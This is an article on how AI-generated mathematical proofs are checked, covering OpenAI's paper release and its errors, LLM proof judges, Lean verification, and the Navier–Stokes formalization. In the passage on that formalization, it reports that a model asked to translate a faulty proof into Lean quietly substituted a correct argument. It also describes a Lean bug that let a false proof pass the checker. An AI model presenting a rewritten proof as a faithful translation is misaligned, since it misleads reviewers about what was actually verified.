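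Accounts differ on who found the error. In Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI attributes the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits experts. Both accounts may be true if several people noticed the error in the same few hours.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the collection, but this is not an error rate, because it covers only problems found within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more errors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a computer-checked proof.

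The two dependent papers may contain no faulty deductions of their own, so a checker that reads one paper at a time and takes cited results as given could pass both. To catch the problem, it would also need a record of which papers depend on which, so that it can reject any paper that relies on a rejected one.

In an informal test of a whole-answer judge, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы*, the model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. This verdict doesn't show that the result is wrong, and because it names no faulty step, a mathematician would still have to read the whole paper.

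### OSVerify on research papers

Nie and colleagues used OSVerify, which first lists possible errors and then votes on each, to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a claimed solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. They used frontier models here instead of the deliberately weaker ones in their benchmark tests. OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes in all 11 preprints, and human experts confirmed them. OpenAI's own models had missed these mistakes. The main conclusions of all 11 still held after revision.

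These errors were therefore recoverable. Rejecting all 11 papers would be correct if the checker's task is to judge whether the proofs hold as written, but wrong if its task is to judge whether the theorems are true.

The result is impressive but hard to generalize, because the 11 preprints are chosen cases reported by the people who developed the method. If the preprints had been drawn at random, we could be 95% confident that at least 76% of such preprints contain a mistake, since 0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05. Nie and colleagues also don't report how many alleged errors experts dismissed, so we can't tell whether there was one false alarm for every real error or twenty. They note that earlier language-model checkers found real errors in published papers but had low precision.

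In another of their cases, OSVerify found a mistake in a draft of the paper that proves the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that was open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers had missed the mistake, as had 12 rounds of AI review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. If each AI round had an independent 20% chance of finding it, all 12 would miss it only about 7% of the time (0.8¹²). Either the chance per round was much lower, or the rounds tended to miss the same mistakes.

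However, any mistake left after 12 rounds is one that those rounds missed. The case shows that a different procedure can find something new at that point, but not that OSVerify would have found the mistakes the earlier rounds caught.

OSVerify has also passed proofs that experts then confirmed. Nie and colleagues combined it with an automated problem solver, which proved three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects distant parts of number theory and geometry. Mathematicians had proved one of the three only under extra assumptions. OSVerify correctly passed all three final proofs, but these passes are little evidence of how often it would also pass flawed ones. With weaker models and a 5% limit on false rejections, it had passed about 40% of the flawed solutions to research problems.

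### Checking every inference by computer

Unlike the checkers described so far, which all use a learned model to judge whether a step holds, a proof assistant uses conventional software. The most widely used proof assistant in AI mathematics is Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Formal proof checking is the strictest kind of step-level check because a small program called the kernel checks every inference against fixed logical rules and accepts or rejects it.

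The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes the principle behind this kind of proof checking, the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats mathematical statements as types in a programming language and proofs as programs. For example, a proof of "if A, then B" is a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel only checks that the program has the right type, and doesn't have to find the program or determine why it works.

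In the x² = 4x solution, the rule for canceling x requires both the equation and a proof that x is not 0. A model that tries to divide by x without that proof gets an error message instead of x = 4. The kernel always catches a missing premise like this, which language-model judges often miss, but it also rejects proofs with harmless omissions, so someone has to write out every routine step.

Formal checking is most useful when a proof is too long for people to referee. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a conventional paper. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker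 the next day and had "full confidence" in the proof. Independent mathematicians also ran several other Lean checkers. As Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out, a false step could have passed only if all of these programs had unnoticed bugs. The checkers' kernels are written in different programming languages, which makes a shared bug unlikely.

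Formalizing an existing proof can also expose gaps in it. Lean (2026) gives the example of a proof by the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze, who had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin formalized and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and made only minor corrections. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced a formal version of the much larger proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, the company reports mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

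After Lean accepts a proof, readers still need to check which assumptions it uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in how Lean extracted pieces of text. For a position far beyond the end of a text, Lean's logical definition gave an empty piece, while the compiled code gave the entire text. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from that contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

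The bug was outside Lean's kernel. The false proof worked only because it used an extra axiom that makes Lean trust the compiled code, and this axiom appears when a user lists the proof's dependencies. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Even before the fix, a reader who checked that list would have caught the trick, but someone who checked only whether Lean accepted the proof would have missed it.

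Readers must also check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The mathematician James Maynard made this point about the Riemann proof to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* AI-written formalizations sometimes leave out part of a theorem or add a convenient hypothesis, and the kernel accepts them because the weaker statement is true. Checking the statement is much less work than checking the proof. When Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, the only Lean that people at Anthropic wrote was the one-line goal.

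### Navier–Stokes: two different proofs

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion can break down when the motion starts out smooth. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a large group of AI agents found a written proof that the equations can break down, finishing about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the result in Lean.

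The checked code doesn't match the written proof, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed. They first illustrate the problem with a simple theorem:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that factors x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and was asked to write the argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. The model returned a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

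They then compared two estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper with the closest Lean theorems:

| | Written proof | Lean code |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on a solution's derivatives up to order m | Uses the source term's derivatives up to order m + 4 | Uses derivatives up to order m + 5 |
| Bound on a term involving pressure | Depends on the size of a velocity difference | Also depends on how fast that difference varies in space |

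In the first row, the Lean theorem is weaker because it requires control of one more derivative. Both arguments sum an infinite series, but the Lean version uses the extra derivative to make the terms shrink faster. Both series converge, so this mismatch alone doesn't suggest a mistake in the paper. In the second row, the Lean proof uses a substantially different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

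Such mismatches arise because the model's task ends when the kernel accepts any proof of the theorem. If a faithful translation fails, as it may when the written proof is flawed, the model revises it, and the revision may repair an error or replace the argument altogether. Unlike the block procedure of Barkallah and colleagues, the kernel does not compare the rewritten proof with the original.

Like an unusually reliable answer check, the Lean code confirms the written proof's conclusion but not the steps the paper takes to reach it. The same caution applies to the 42% of main results in OpenAI's October collection that have a Lean proof. A lemma in the accompanying manuscript could still be false, so a reader who wants to reuse it has to check it separately.

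Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This rules out a program that always translates faithfully, but it doesn't show that translating a particular paper faithfully is impossible. The practical damage in this case seems limited. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

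### Who does the checking

Three weeks before OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts, the mathematician Henry Cohn warned about such releases in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog. Technical debt is a software term for the later work that a quick solution creates. As Nie and colleagues summarize Cohn's warning, people who produce AI-generated solutions without verifying them can irresponsibly shift substantial work onto the research community.

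The October release shows how large that shift can be. If an expert needed a week to check each of the 372 families of results (an invented figure), checking them all would take one person about seven years. Finding the relevant papers also takes time. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one was formally verified.

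OpenAI has promised to add formal proofs and corrections, and to fund workshops where mathematicians can interpret the results. Townsend thinks it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That order would have been sensible, because the company has the model and the computers and would have done the first round of checking itself. Outside experts would still have had to judge the statements and written explanations.

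Leslie Ann Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, is more optimistic about correctness. In *Mathematics and AI*, Goldberg (2026) predicts that the results in OpenAI's collection will be true, because people can and will check the Lean translations. This is a good answer to Cohn for results that have a translation, but more than half of the main results in the October collection had none when OpenAI published it. For those results, the burden remains until somebody writes a translation or reads the proof. Goldberg also leaves open whether the manuscripts contain proofs that people can read and learn from.

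Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis without fully understanding it. Lean can't answer that objection, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether anyone understands it. Tao suggests dividing the work between people and machines. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, he proposes large mathematical challenges in which proof assistants verify the solutions, and libraries of rough machine-made proofs that people refine.

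OpenAI handled a later result more cautiously. On October 26 it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, rests on a sound mathematical foundation. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This spares other mathematicians from refereeing a proof that may be unsound, but they can't look for gaps in it until the committee publishes it.
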